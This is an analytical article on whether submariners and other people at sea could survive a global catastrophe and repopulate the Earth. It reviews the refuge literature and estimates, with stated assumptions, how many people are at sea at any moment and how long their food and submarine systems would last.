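# Submarine crews and ships at sea as possible survivors of a global catastrophe

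## Why people at sea come up in debates about human extinction

A global catastrophe is an event that does grave harm to people across the whole world, such as a large nuclear war or a pandemic far deadlier than any on record. At any moment, a large number of people are at sea, meaning aboard a vessel that is under way or away from port, and a few thousand of them are in submarines that stay hidden for months. People who write about human extinction sometimes name these crews among the likely survivors, claiming that they may outlive a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone on land and could then carry on the species.

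*People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that an engineered pandemic could kill billions but would almost certainly miss at least a few hundred or a few thousand people in bunkers, in submarines and among remote peoples ("sardines" is sailors' slang for submariners). It adds that those survivors could probably repopulate the Earth over many generations, and concludes that biological risks deserve less priority than dangers that would spare no one. If the claim about survivors is wrong, the argument for moving money and effort away from pandemics is weaker.

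### Mass death, collapse and extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes that arguments about survivors often confuse: the death of a large part of humanity, the collapse of civilization, and extinction. Extinction in their strict biological sense means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction as long as anyone lived. Collapse is a large and lasting loss of the organization, technology, economic capacity and institutions that sustain present-day civilization. It becomes irreversible only when people have permanently lost the means to restore enough of that capacity. Evidence for one outcome does not establish the next, because people live far apart, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt.

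They also distinguish extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce. An all-male submarine crew that outlived everyone else would only delay extinction by a lifetime. Sienicki and Sienicki also use separate symbols for the chance of avoiding extinction after a given disaster, $Q_{\text{bio}}$, and the chance of keeping or restoring civilization, $Q_{\text{civ}}$. Crews at sea might raise $Q_{\text{bio}}$ while hardly changing $Q_{\text{civ}}$.

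In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how many people would have to die in a collapse before extinction became likely. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government) at the same time for more than six months. She worked through three cases and then guessed at the number of deaths that would make extinction likely.

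| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction as a fairly direct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| Between 99.999% and 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

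These are one researcher's judgements, and she calls them a first step. Much of the optimism comes from the number of separate groups. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. That chance rises quickly if one cause can reach many groups at once. People at sea come up in this debate because a crew that left port before the disaster began is about as independent of events on land as any group can be, at least until its food runs out.

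Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, makes a similar calculation in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed close to 100%, and that the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. Crews in mid-ocean would already be isolated when an outbreak began.

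Forecasters also consider extinction much less likely than a catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 9% and 1%. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. Humanity would therefore count as extinct if only a few thousand submariners survived.

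### The vessels

Six kinds of vessel come up in the discussion. A ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles. It has to stay hidden so that its country can strike back even after losing everything on land, and its crew normally spends a whole patrol at sea without entering a port. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green (2017) chose the American Ohio class, which has a crew of 155, as the best candidate for a refuge. An attack submarine hunts ships and other submarines. It is smaller, typically has less endurance, and usually calls at ports during a deployment, which is a longer period away from home than a patrol. Some attack submarines have nuclear reactors (SSNs). Most of the others run on diesel engines and batteries and need air from the surface to recharge.

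Merchant ships carry cargo such as containers, oil, grain and ore between ports, and have small crews for their size. Fishing vessels range from open boats that return the same day to factory trawlers that freeze their catch aboard and stay out for weeks or months. Of the crews discussed here, only fishing crews gather food as their ordinary work. A large cruise ship holds thousands of passengers and crew, women and men, but it stops at a port every few days and depends on the supplies it loads there. Surface warships, from patrol boats to aircraft carriers, can take on food, fuel and spare parts from another vessel without entering port, which navies call replenishment at sea.

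Unlike a surface ship, a submarine can isolate its crew from the Earth's surface. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, call complete isolation from the surface the gold standard for a refuge, whether underground, underwater or in space. They also want a refuge to be secret, self-sufficient and always occupied, with enough people to repopulate the world and a supply of seeds, tools and books. A ballistic-missile submarine on patrol does well on isolation, secrecy and constant occupation but poorly on the rest, because it grows no food and its navy chose the crew to run a warship.

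Turchin and Green leave surface ships out of their analysis, along with Antarctic bases and remote islands, because they fall short of the gold standard. As a result, the published argument about people at sea is mostly about submariners, although far more people are on ships.

### Beckstead's three conditions

The philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote in answer to people such as the economist Robin Hanson, who had proposed stocked and permanently staffed shelters as insurance against extinction. Such a shelter would cost a great deal for each life it saved. It might still be a bargain if it allowed all later generations to exist, which is why the idea attracts people who give great weight to the distant future. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, uses "refuge" for a place designed to be especially likely to survive a global catastrophe and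 to help with the recovery. To build one is to bet that three conditions will all hold:

1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They then have advantages that let them help civilization recover, when others could not do so without them.

If any one of these conditions isn't met, the special case for the refuge fails. The third is the hardest to meet, partly because the world already has places that serve some of a refuge's purposes, though nobody planned them as refuges. Beckstead lists government bunkers, private shelters, more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, and submarine crews. He cites US Navy figures showing that a submarine crew typically has more than 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days, but he doubts that crews have the mix of women and men they would need.

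Submariners have an advantage over officials with a place in a bunker, who might not reach it in the minutes between a missile warning and the explosion, because a crew on patrol is already inside its refuge. But every other group on the list makes it less likely that humanity's survival would ever depend on a submarine. Whole regions might also serve as refuges. A paper summarized in the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) treats China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, and suggests that a refuge may not need to be geographically isolated at all. The pandemic was a fairly mild test, since the disease killed only a small share of the people who caught it. Still, a region that can close its borders has farms, hospitals and children, which a submarine lacks.

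Beckstead then goes through the proposed catastrophes one by one. He classes alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines and certain physics disasters as overkill, because they would destroy the refuge too. Others are underkill, because they would leave so many people and resources that nobody would need a refuge. Earthquakes are his clearest example. Rock gives way before it can store enough strain for a quake much above magnitude 9.6, and an earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 without becoming a global catastrophe. He sets aside others, including climate change and nearby supernovae, because the environmental damage would outlast any stay in a shelter.

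Beckstead finds only two proposed disasters in which people in a refuge might be the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and cobalt bombs, hypothetical nuclear weapons that would spread long-lived radioactive material over the Earth. He doubts the first because the pandemic would also have to reach uncontacted peoples. He doubts the second because there is no public record of anyone building a cobalt bomb, and the fallout would be hard to spread evenly enough.

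Beckstead is a little more hopeful about two broader situations, a worldwide food crisis and a breakdown of social order. In either, a refuge could offer isolation and organization, though it would add almost nothing to the world's stock of food or people. A hidden, well-stocked group might escape the fighting over food and the pressure to share it, and after a terrible plague it could work together while other survivors were still scattered. Beckstead considers these the most promising benefits of a refuge but finds it "somewhat doubtful" that they would prove crucial.

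In one respect, his test is too strict for people at sea. He was asking whether to spend money on new refuges, which would be wasted if enough people survived elsewhere anyway. Submarines and ships exist for other reasons, so they cost nothing extra as refuges, and no money is lost if they turn out to be redundant. It would then be a mistake, though, to rely on them to prevent human extinction.

### The case for submarines as cheap refuges

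Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green found several novels about submarines as refuges, beginning with Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), but hardly any research. They argue that navies have already paid for most of what a refuge requires. A nuclear submarine generates its own power, makes fresh water and oxygen from seawater, and withstands pressure and nearby explosions. The ocean carries away its reactor's heat, whereas getting rid of reactor heat is a serious problem for a bunker deep underground. A submarine can also move away from danger, and hostile survivors would have trouble finding it.

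Turchin and Green do not think this makes current submarines good refuges. They wrote in 2017 that submarines could serve "only incidentally, and not very effectively", chiefly because so few women were aboard. They proposed small changes: crews that are half female, agricultural seeds, practical books, several tons of survival equipment, and instructions on what to do after a catastrophe. If most of the world's submarines adopted these changes, there would be 20 to 60 refuges that also continued their military work. They roughly estimated the cost at $1 million to $100 million, compared with up to $1 billion to convert one old submarine into a dedicated refuge. They calculate that an Ohio-class submarine could carry five years of supplies if food replaced its missiles, but a crew could carry close to that much only on a submarine converted in this way.

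They also concede that in the most plausible catastrophes more people would survive on land than in submarines, since even a disaster that killed 999 people in 1,000 would leave millions alive. They put the chance that submarine refuges would secure human survival at somewhere between 1% and 10%, depending on the event, but don't show how they arrived at that range. They call refuges a "Plan B" and would rather see the dangers removed. Submarines would therefore matter only if something, such as lasting contamination, kept killing the survivors on land, or if those survivors were too scattered to recover unaided.

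Turchin and Green think this could happen in more kinds of catastrophe than Beckstead does. They say he limits it to pandemics and cobalt bombs and underestimates both, because new technology may make each much more likely within decades. They add other hazards: a computer virus that turns the world's robots against people, a temporary burst of extreme heat, an asteroid impact, vast volcanic eruptions, a poisoned atmosphere, and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Beckstead classes gamma-ray bursts, which are intense flashes of radiation from space, as lasting environmental damage that a refuge would not help people survive. Turchin and Green answer that a submarine could move to a part of the ocean where the Earth blocks the source. That would protect the crew from the radiation, but it would not repair the land they must eventually live on.

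Part of the dispute comes from a narrow reading of Beckstead. He named pandemics and cobalt bombs as the only cases in which a refuge might hold the *sole* survivors, but he allowed that refuges might also help in food crises and social collapse. Turchin and Green's picture of submarines as centres of knowledge and coordination is close to what he had in mind. The real disagreement is about how likely the sole-survivor cases are. Turchin and Green expect engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination to become serious threats, and they give weight to unknown dangers. Beckstead expects unknown dangers to follow the pattern of the known ones, so that in most of them a refuge would not decide whether humanity survives.

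Turchin and Green use asteroids to illustrate what share of catastrophes might be ones where submarines make the difference. Asteroids about 10 km across are roughly 30 times rarer than those about 1 km across, and 100 km asteroids are 30 times rarer again. For every 900 impacts of the smallest size, there would be 30 of the middle size and one of the largest. If people would survive a 1 km impact without submarines (underkill), submarines could make the difference at 10 km, and a 100 km impact would cause extinction whatever anyone did (overkill), then about 97% of impacts are underkill, submarines help in 3%, and 0.1% are overkill.

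Turchin and Green call asteroids an "admittedly imperfect" guide and warn that the pattern does not hold for every kind of catastrophe. That warning deserves more weight than the percentages, which depend entirely on the assumption that each step up in size is 30 times rarer. If each step were only three times rarer, the same calculation would give 69%, 23% and 8%. Some hazards also don't come in a range of sizes that get steadily rarer. Unlike an asteroid impact, a pathogen can be designed to kill everyone, and its designer may have thought about the people who are hardest to reach. Turchin and Green treat a malicious superintelligence as overkill in every case.

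Whether crews at sea meet Beckstead's second and third conditions depends on facts that neither paper examines closely. These include how many people are at sea on an ordinary day, in which kinds of vessel, and how long they could stay there on the food left aboard when the catastrophe begins. It also matters which dangers would pass within that time, and which would persist on shore or spread to the ships. Finally, a crew that landed safely would need enough women and men, skills and supplies to found a lasting population.

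## How many people are at sea at any moment

Nobody publishes a worldwide count of the people at sea on a given day. Denmark has something close to one for its own register. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Seafarers on Danish ships*, shipowners report once a year how many seafarers are aboard their ships on one specific day. The only way to get a worldwide figure is to estimate each group separately and add the results.

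Roughly 5 million people are at sea at any moment. More than half are in small fishing boats that return the same day, and about 2.2 million are on larger vessels. Only the figures for merchant crews and American warships are based on recent published counts. The others depend on round assumptions, which are stated below so that readers with better numbers can replace them. "At sea" includes ships anchored outside a harbor but not ships tied up in port.

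### Merchant crews

The *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), which the shipping associations BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping publish every five years, estimates that 2,565,580 people hold the certificates that international rules require for work on merchant ships. Of these, 1,048,980 are officers and 1,516,600 are ratings, meaning crew members who are not officers. The report estimates that the merchant fleet's 85,148 ships need 2,547,790 seafarers. Supply and demand differ by less than 1%, so starting from either would give much the same estimate of how many people are at sea.

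Seafarers work for some months and then go home on leave while someone else takes their place. A company has to employ both people, so neither figure is the number of people aboard at any moment. BIMCO (2026) wrote in its press release that 2.57 million seafarers "currently serve the fleet". The trade news site gCaptain went further in *Global Shipping Needs 114,000 More Officers by 2030* (2026) and described the same 2.57 million people as serving "aboard" the ships.

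The questionnaires behind the workforce reports indicate that the demand figures include seafarers on leave as well as those aboard. *Cuestionario de BIMCO e ICS* (Seco 2020) introduced the 2021 version, which the Spanish shipowners' association sent to its members. That questionnaire includes a question on the "seafarer-berth ratio", the number of seafarers a company needs to keep one position filled, allowing for leave and training. At a ratio of 2:1, one officer is aboard while another is on leave. In 2021 the International Chamber of Shipping reported an average of 1.4 officers per berth and mentioned this as a possible reason for the shortage of officers.

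For the 2026 edition, companies had to state how many seafarers they had at sea and how many were ashore and ready to replace them. BIMCO and ICS's *BIMCO ICS Manpower Report Survey* gives the examples of a general cargo operation with 20 people at sea and 10 ashore, and a gas carrier operation with 22 at sea and 15 ashore. These work out at 1.5 and 1.7 seafarers per berth, but they are weak evidence about the real average because they only show companies how to fill in the form.

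Crew size is a better check. Demand for seafarers averages 30 per ship, but cruise ships raise that average. They account for 14.0% of demand for officers and 22.5% for ratings, or about 481,000 people. Without them, demand is about 2.07 million, or 24 people per ship.

According to *Frequently asked questions about how COVID-19 is impacting seafarers*, published by the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, nearly one million seafarers are working aboard some 60,000 large cargo vessels on any given day, or about 17 per ship. The demand figure of 24 per ship is a little under 1.5 times that, so it almost certainly includes relief crews. The comparison is rough because the larger fleet also contains ferries, offshore supply vessels and small coastal ships. The pandemic also showed that relief crews are separate from the people aboard. In July 2021, about 250,000 seafarers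 were stuck aboard after their contracts had run out, while a similar number of replacements waited to join.

The number aboard is therefore demand divided by the number of seafarers per berth:

| Seafarers per berth | Aboard merchant ships other than cruise ships | Crew aboard cruise ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1,476,000 | 343,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,378,000 | 321,000 |
| 1.7 | 1,216,000 | 283,000 |
| 2.0 | 1,034,000 | 240,000 |

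A ratio of 1.5 is the most reasonable choice. The reported ratio of 1.4 applied only to officers. If ratings get less leave than officers, more people are aboard than the table shows.

The 2026 figures may also be too high. The fleet grew by 14% in five years, but demand for seafarers grew by 35%, and demand for ratings by 46%. Demand per ship rose from about 25 people to 30. BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping attribute the rise to a bigger fleet and the recovery from the pandemic, but they also refined their methods between the two editions. If demand had grown only as fast as the fleet, a ratio of 1.5 would give 1.43 million people aboard, including cruise crews, instead of 1.70 million.

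Some of these people are in port. In 2024, the median port call lasted 2.7 days for dry bulk carriers, 1.5 for tankers, 0.9 for ships carrying loose general cargo and 0.8 for container ships, according to *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Calculating the share of the year that ships spend in port also requires knowing how often they call.

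The share of time that container ships spend in port can be estimated from their port calls. They made about 260,000 calls in each half of 2024, or 520,000 in the year. At the median stay of 0.8 days, that is 416,000 ship-days in port. If there are about 6,500 container ships, they have 2.37 million ship-days a year in total, so they spend about 18% of their time in port. The true share is probably higher, because a few very long stays raise the average above the median.

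For the other ship types, estimating the share of time spent in port requires assuming a passage length. A bulk carrier that sails for 12 days between ports would spend 18% of its time in port, as would a tanker that sails for seven days. A general cargo ship on three-day passages would spend 23%. Ferries and harbor-based vessels must spend more, and some ships are idle.

Crews waiting at anchor for a berth count as at sea, although many are within sight of the harbor. University College London and the consultancy UMAS found that ships spend 4–6% of their operating time, or 15 to 22 days a year, at anchor outside ports, according to India Shipping News' *Waiting time in port represents major inefficiency and GHG savings opportunity*.

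If three-quarters of merchant crew members are at sea at any moment, that is about 1.03 million people, not counting cruise ships. Taking 65% of the lowest figure in the table and 85% of the highest gives a range of 670,000 to 1.25 million.

### Cruise passengers and crew

Cruise lines count passengers by the year, so the number afloat on one day has to come from a calculation. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, is made for this:

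$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $L$ is the average number of people in a system, $\lambda$ is the rate at which they enter it, and $W$ is the average time each person stays. The law holds even if people arrive unevenly, as long as the number in the system stays stable over the long run.

Suppose 35 million people a year take an ocean cruise, roughly the level of the mid-2020s, and the average cruise lasts seven days. Together they would spend 245 million days aboard each year, which means an average of about 671,000 passengers on cruise ships at any moment. Each additional million passengers a year would add about 19,000 to that average, and making the average cruise a day longer would add about 96,000.

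The result fits the estimate of 321,000 crew aboard, since it would mean about two passengers for every crew member, which is plausible for a large cruise ship. This ratio also implies that the workforce figures include many of the cooks, cleaners and waiters, since navigating the ships and running their engines would take far fewer people.

A cruise ship on a seven-day trip with four nine-hour port calls, plus ten hours to change passengers between trips, spends 46 of its 168 hours in port. At that rate, 73% of the people aboard cruise ships are at sea at any moment, or about 490,000 passengers and 234,000 crew. Reasonable changes to the inputs give 400,000 to 600,000 passengers and 155,000 to 275,000 crew.

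The total leaves out ferry passengers, who are numerous but spend little time at sea. By Little's law, a billion one-hour passenger crossings a year would put only 114,000 people at sea at a time, all of them within an hour or so of a dock.

### Fishing crews

Tens of millions of people fish for a living, but many work on rivers and lakes, and most of those who go to sea come home the same day. Employment figures are therefore a poor guide to how many are at sea at any moment, and an even poorer one to how many are far from land.

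For day boats, suppose that 15 million people fish at sea from small craft, that each goes out 200 days a year, and that a trip lasts eight hours. The average number out is then

$$15{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{200}{365} \times \frac{8}{24} \approx 2.7 \text{ million}.$$

If 10 million people each spent six hours at sea on 150 days a year, an average of 1 million would be at sea at any moment. With 20 million people, 250 days and ten hours, the average would be 5.7 million. The number also varies with the hour, since many boats along a coast leave and return together. This group is the largest in the estimate and the least certain, but the uncertainty has little effect on the argument about survival, because these boats carry at most a day's food and water and a disaster on shore would reach their crews the same evening.

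Fishing vessels that stay out for days or weeks need a separate estimate. A length of 24 meters is a convenient dividing line, though some smaller boats make long trips and some larger ones do not. If there are 55,000 fishing vessels of at least that length, with an average crew of 13 and 55% of them at sea, about 390,000 people are aboard. Other plausible assumptions give totals from 180,000 (40,000 vessels, crews of 10, 45% at sea) to 910,000 (70,000 vessels, crews of 20, 65% at sea).

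### Warships

The US Navy is unusually open about its surface fleet. The news service of the US Naval Institute, a private association, regularly publishes how many ships are deployed and how many are under way. Only the number under way measures how many ships are at sea, because a deployed ship may be in a foreign port and a ship that is not deployed may be training off its home coast.

| Date | US battle force | Deployed | Under way |
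|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 294 | 99 | 72 |
| July 2022 | 298 | 110 | 60 |
| June 2024 | 296 | 101 | 80 |

The 2021 row comes from USNI News (2021), the 2022 row from a copy of the tracker in *New Format USNI News Fleet and Marine Tracker* (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2022), and the 2024 row from USNI News (2024). Between 20% and 27% of the battle force was under way on these dates. In July 2022 the most ships were deployed but the fewest were under way. As in November 2021, 44 deployed ships were under way, but only 16 non-deployed ships were, compared with 28 in 2021.

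Marine Cyprus' *USNI News Fleet and Marine Tracker* (2026), an AI-written summary of the February count, gives a higher number for 2026, with 97 of 292 ships "underway". This may well be the number *deployed* instead, since it is close to the number deployed in earlier years. This year is also a poor guide to peacetime. In April the United States had three aircraft carriers in the Middle East at once for the first time since 2003, according to TWZ's *Carrier Tracker As of April 26, 2026* (2026).

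The trackers do not include crew sizes, which range from perhaps a hundred people on a supply ship to thousands on an aircraft carrier, so an average of 400 is a guess. With 70 ships under way, that average gives 28,000 people. Using 60 to 80 ships and average crews of 300 to 500 gives 18,000 to 40,000. A few of these people may be submariners, because the battle force includes submarines, but the overlap is too small to matter.

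The rest of the world is harder to estimate. Most other navies have smaller ships and keep them closer to home. If these navies have 2,000 vessels large enough to stay out for several days, with 15% under way and 120 people on each, they add 36,000 people. If 10% to 20% of the vessels are under way with crews of 100 to 150, they add 20,000 to 60,000. All the world's warships would then have about 64,000 people at sea, with a range of 38,000 to 100,000.

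### Submarines

Turchin and Green give two very different counts of submarines that could serve as refuges. In their text, they put 35 to 70 nuclear submarines at sea at any given moment. In their table of possible refuges, they put the present number at 10, with about 1,000 people aboard. They do not explain the difference. At 100 to 155 people per boat, the count in the text would mean between 3,500 and nearly 11,000 people, up to about eleven times as many as in the table.

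The table may cover only ballistic-missile submarines on patrol. Turchin and Green counted about 38 ballistic-missile submarines, and a quarter of that is close to 10. But ten Ohio-class submarines would carry 1,550 people, not the 1,000 in the table. The text and table also differ on their plan to give existing submarines extra equipment. In the text it would create 20 to 60 refuges, but in the table it involves one to ten submarines.

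Submarine movements are secret, so the range in the text also rests on a guess that half of the world's active nuclear submarines, estimated at 130 to 150, were at sea. Half of 140 is 70, the top of the range, and the bottom corresponds to a quarter of 140.

Treating each country separately gives a slightly better estimate. The fleet sizes below are Turchin and Green's, from around 2014, and the shares at sea are assumptions. The assumed share for the United States is slightly higher than the 20–27% for its whole battle force, because each Ohio-class submarine has two alternating crews and can spend more of the year at sea. The share for Russia is much lower because many of its submarines were inactive and awaiting extensive repairs. The calculation uses an average crew of 140 for American submarines, a little below the Ohio class's 155, and 100 for all others.

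| Country | Nuclear submarines | Assumed share at sea | Boats at sea | People at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 25–35% | 19–26 | 2,660–3,640 |
| Russia | 45 | 5–15% | 2–7 | 200–700 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 10–25% | 1–3 | 100–300 |
| France | 10 | 10–30% | 1–3 | 100–300 |
| China | 10 | 10–30% | 1–3 | 100–300 |
| Total | 153 | | 24–42 | 3,160–5,240 |

The fleets have changed since then. China has built more nuclear submarines, the United States has retired older ones, and India now has a few. Those changes partly cancel out, and they affect the estimate less than the share of boats at sea, which navies keep secret. The midpoint is about 33 boats and 4,200 people, with the boat count just below Turchin and Green's range. Perhaps 10 to 15 of the boats, carrying between 1,000 and 2,300 people in total, are ballistic-missile submarines on patrol. Their crews fit the usual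 picture of a hidden refuge, but together they number fewer than the people on one large cruise ship.

If there are 300 diesel-electric submarines worldwide, with 10% at sea and 40 people on each, they add 1,200 people. Having 5–15% at sea with crews of 30 to 50 would give a range of 450 to 2,250. This brings the total at sea on all submarines to about 5,400 people, with a range of 3,600 to 7,500.

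### The total, and how many could stay out

| Group | Estimated number at sea | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant crews, except on cruise ships | 1,030,000 | 670,000–1,250,000 |
| Cruise passengers | 490,000 | 400,000–600,000 |
| Cruise crews | 234,000 | 155,000–275,000 |
| Crews of larger fishing vessels | 390,000 | 180,000–910,000 |
| Warship crews | 64,000 | 38,000–100,000 |
| Submarine crews | 5,400 | 3,600–7,500 |
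| Total without day boats | 2.2 million | 1.4–3.1 million |
| Fishers in day boats | 2.7 million | 1.0–5.7 million |
| Total | 5.0 million | 2.5–8.8 million |

The range for each total runs from the sum of the low figures to the sum of the high ones. The true total is unlikely to be near either end, because the estimates for every group would have to be wrong in the same direction.

In a catastrophe, what matters is how long each crew can wait before it needs a port. A ship designed to carry 45 days of food rarely has 45 days left. On average it is somewhere between one visit to the supplier and the next. Suppose that a vessel has $M$ days of food just after restocking and restocks every $T$ days. At a random moment, its remaining stores are equally likely to be anywhere between $M-T$ and $M$ days. The chance that they will last more than $t$ days is

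$$P(R>t)=\frac{M-t}{T}$$

whenever $t$ lies between those two limits. Below the lower limit the chance is 1, and above the upper limit it is 0. An ocean-going ship that loads 45 days of food every 30 days therefore always has at least 15 days left, and has a 50% chance of having more than 30.

The next table applies this formula with simple guesses about stores. It assumes that 80% of merchant crews are on ocean-going ships and that half the crews of larger fishing vessels are on long trips. It also assumes that crews don't ration their stores, catch fish or eat food from the cargo, and that no other ship brings supplies.

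| Group | Food after restocking (days) | Days between restocking | People with more than a week left | People with more than 30 days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-going merchant ships | 45 | 30 | 830,000 | 410,000 |
| Coastal merchant ships | 10 | 6 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Cruise ships, passengers and crew | 10 | 7 | 310,000 | 0 |
| Fishing vessels on long trips | 60 | 45 | 200,000 | 130,000 |
| Fishing vessels on short trips | 14 | 10 | 140,000 | 0 |
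| Day boats | Under 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warships | 40 | 20 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| Nuclear submarines | 90 | 75 | 4,200 | 3,400 |
| Diesel-electric submarines | 45 | 30 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Total | | | 1.6 million | 580,000 |

About a third of the 5 million people at sea could stay out for more than a week, and little more than a tenth for more than a month. Everyone on day boats would have to return at once, and everyone on cruise ships within ten days. Submariners make up only 0.1% of the people at sea, but 0.7% of those who could stay out for a month.

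The one-month figure depends mainly on how much food merchant ships carry. If ocean-going ships carried 60 days of food after restocking, instead of 45, all 830,000 people on them would have more than a month of food left, and the total would rise to about 1 million. If they carried only 30 days of food, none of those people would have more than a month left, and the total would fall to about 170,000, most of them on fishing vessels.

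## How long a submarine can stay out, and what ends a patrol

A nuclear submarine can make electricity, breathable air and fresh water for as long as its machinery works, but it has to carry its food. The Royal Navy's *HMS Vanguard (S28)*, a page about one of Britain's ballistic-missile submarines, describes the boat's range as "limited only by the amount of food onboard". A crew cut off from its base would run short of food within months, though the machinery might last for years.

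Most of the public evidence on very long patrols is British. Britain always keeps at least one ballistic-missile submarine at sea, and a shortage of working boats has forced crews to stay out far longer than the navy once intended.

### What a submarine renews and what it uses up

A submarine's reactor makes steam, which drives the propeller and the generators. Turchin and Green estimate that an Ohio-class reactor runs for 15 to 20 years between refuelings, and that reactors in the next American class will run for 40 to 50 years. If a reactor core lasts 20 years and the catastrophe comes at a random moment, the average boat would have ten years of fuel left, and only one in 20 would have less than a year. A core holds a fixed amount of energy, so a crew could make it last longer by moving slowly.

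**Oxygen.** A machine passes an electric current through purified water and splits it into hydrogen and oxygen:

$$2\,\mathrm{H_2O} \rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{H_2} + \mathrm{O_2}$$

A nuclear submarine makes oxygen by splitting water with electricity from its reactor, and it discharges the hydrogen into the sea. A person uses about 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, so a crew of 155 needs 130 kg, which takes about 146 kg of water and roughly 40 kilowatts of power, a tiny part of the reactor's output. The food will run out before the water or the power does, so the oxygen supply is most likely to fail because the equipment that splits the water breaks down.

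**Carbon dioxide.** People in a sealed hull would suffocate from carbon dioxide long before they ran out of oxygen. For everyday use, nuclear submarines have scrubbers filled with a liquid amine, which absorbs carbon dioxide when cool and releases it when heated. The boat pumps the gas overboard and reuses the liquid. The amine slowly breaks down, so the crew has to top it up with modest quantities. Turchin and Green consider carbon dioxide a serious obstacle to long stays because they believe submarines typically absorb it with single-use chemicals, but nuclear submarines carry those, such as lithium hydroxide, for emergencies.

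The record patrols also suggest that single-use chemicals can't be the main way to remove carbon dioxide. A person breathes out about 1 kg of the gas a day, and absorbing it takes slightly more than 1 kg of lithium hydroxide. A crew of 140 would need about 33 tonnes of lithium hydroxide for a 217-day patrol, and food already fills almost every spare space on the boat.

Submarines make fresh water by distilling seawater or forcing it through membranes that hold back the salt. They can do this indefinitely but only slowly, which probably explains why crews have to ration water. The Sunday Post reported that some submariners could shower for only 20 seconds every two days.

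**Food.** A submarine cannot produce any of its own food. A ballistic-missile submarine takes on more than 75 tonnes for over 160 people, according to Logistics Matters (2025), a magazine by the Royal Navy's logistics specialists. The crew stores it in almost every free space, which the navy calls cram stowage. Fresh produce lasts two to three weeks, according to an opinion article in the UK Defence Journal. The freezer holds 90 days of food, according to Zane Utley, a former chef aboard HMS Vengeance, in Forces News' *Are record-breaking patrols pushing Royal Navy submarine crews to breaking point?* (2026). The rest has to be canned or dried.

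Freeze-dried food suits a submarine especially well because it weighs less and the boat can make the water to rehydrate it, though it still takes up room. The catering team writing in Logistics Matters had five freeze-dried proteins on the menu and planned to add vegetables and cheese. The UK Defence Journal article recommends vacuum-packed cooked meals instead. According to the article, these could double a 90-day stock. The chef Heston Blumenthal demonstrated the method aboard HMS Turbulent in 2011, but the navy shelved the idea.

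How long 75 tonnes of food lasts depends mostly on how much of that weight is water and packaging. Divided among 160 people, it comes to 469 kg each, enough for 94 days at 5 kg a day, 156 days at 3 kg, or 276 days at 1.7 kg, the weight of the NASA ration that Turchin and Green cite. The same load could therefore last an ordinary patrol if the food is wet and bulky, or a very long one if it is mostly dried.

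Some of the food on board may spoil. The cold rooms on Britain's aging boats often fail, and damaged packaging lets in damp and insects. When the cold rooms broke down on HMS Triumph, an attack submarine waiting at its base, the crew unloaded a full stock of food and replaced it. A crew at sea would have to eat the thawed food quickly or throw it away.

Submariners can repair a lot at sea, but only with the parts and materials aboard. According to Logistics Matters, the reactor and other systems need many chemicals and lubricants, which often take a long time to deliver. Even a small fault can be dangerous. The Sunday Post reported that a broken depth gauge let a British submarine with 140 people aboard sink toward the depth at which the sea could crush it, before engineers noticed the problem. It also reported that the navy was taking parts from some submarines to keep others running.

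Salt water corrodes a submarine's hull, and algae and barnacles grow on it. The crew cannot clean or repaint the outside while the submarine is submerged. The damage builds up slowly, so it matters over years rather than weeks.

Food runs out first because the crew eats every day and can't replace what it eats. Maintenance is the second limit because machines can keep working after they are due in a dockyard, though with a growing risk of a fault the crew can't fix. The order often looks different in peacetime. An article in Logistics Matters explains that food and fuel limit surface ships, whereas submarines carry enough food for a "triple digit" number of days, so their planners worry more about repairs. Those planners can count on having a port, which a crew might not have after a catastrophe.

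Diesel-electric submarines have much less independence, because recharging their batteries takes both fuel and air. The crew has to surface or raise a breathing tube (a snorkel) above the waves. Some newer boats also carry liquid oxygen for fuel cells or special engines, which lets them stay under for two or three weeks at low speed before the oxygen runs out.

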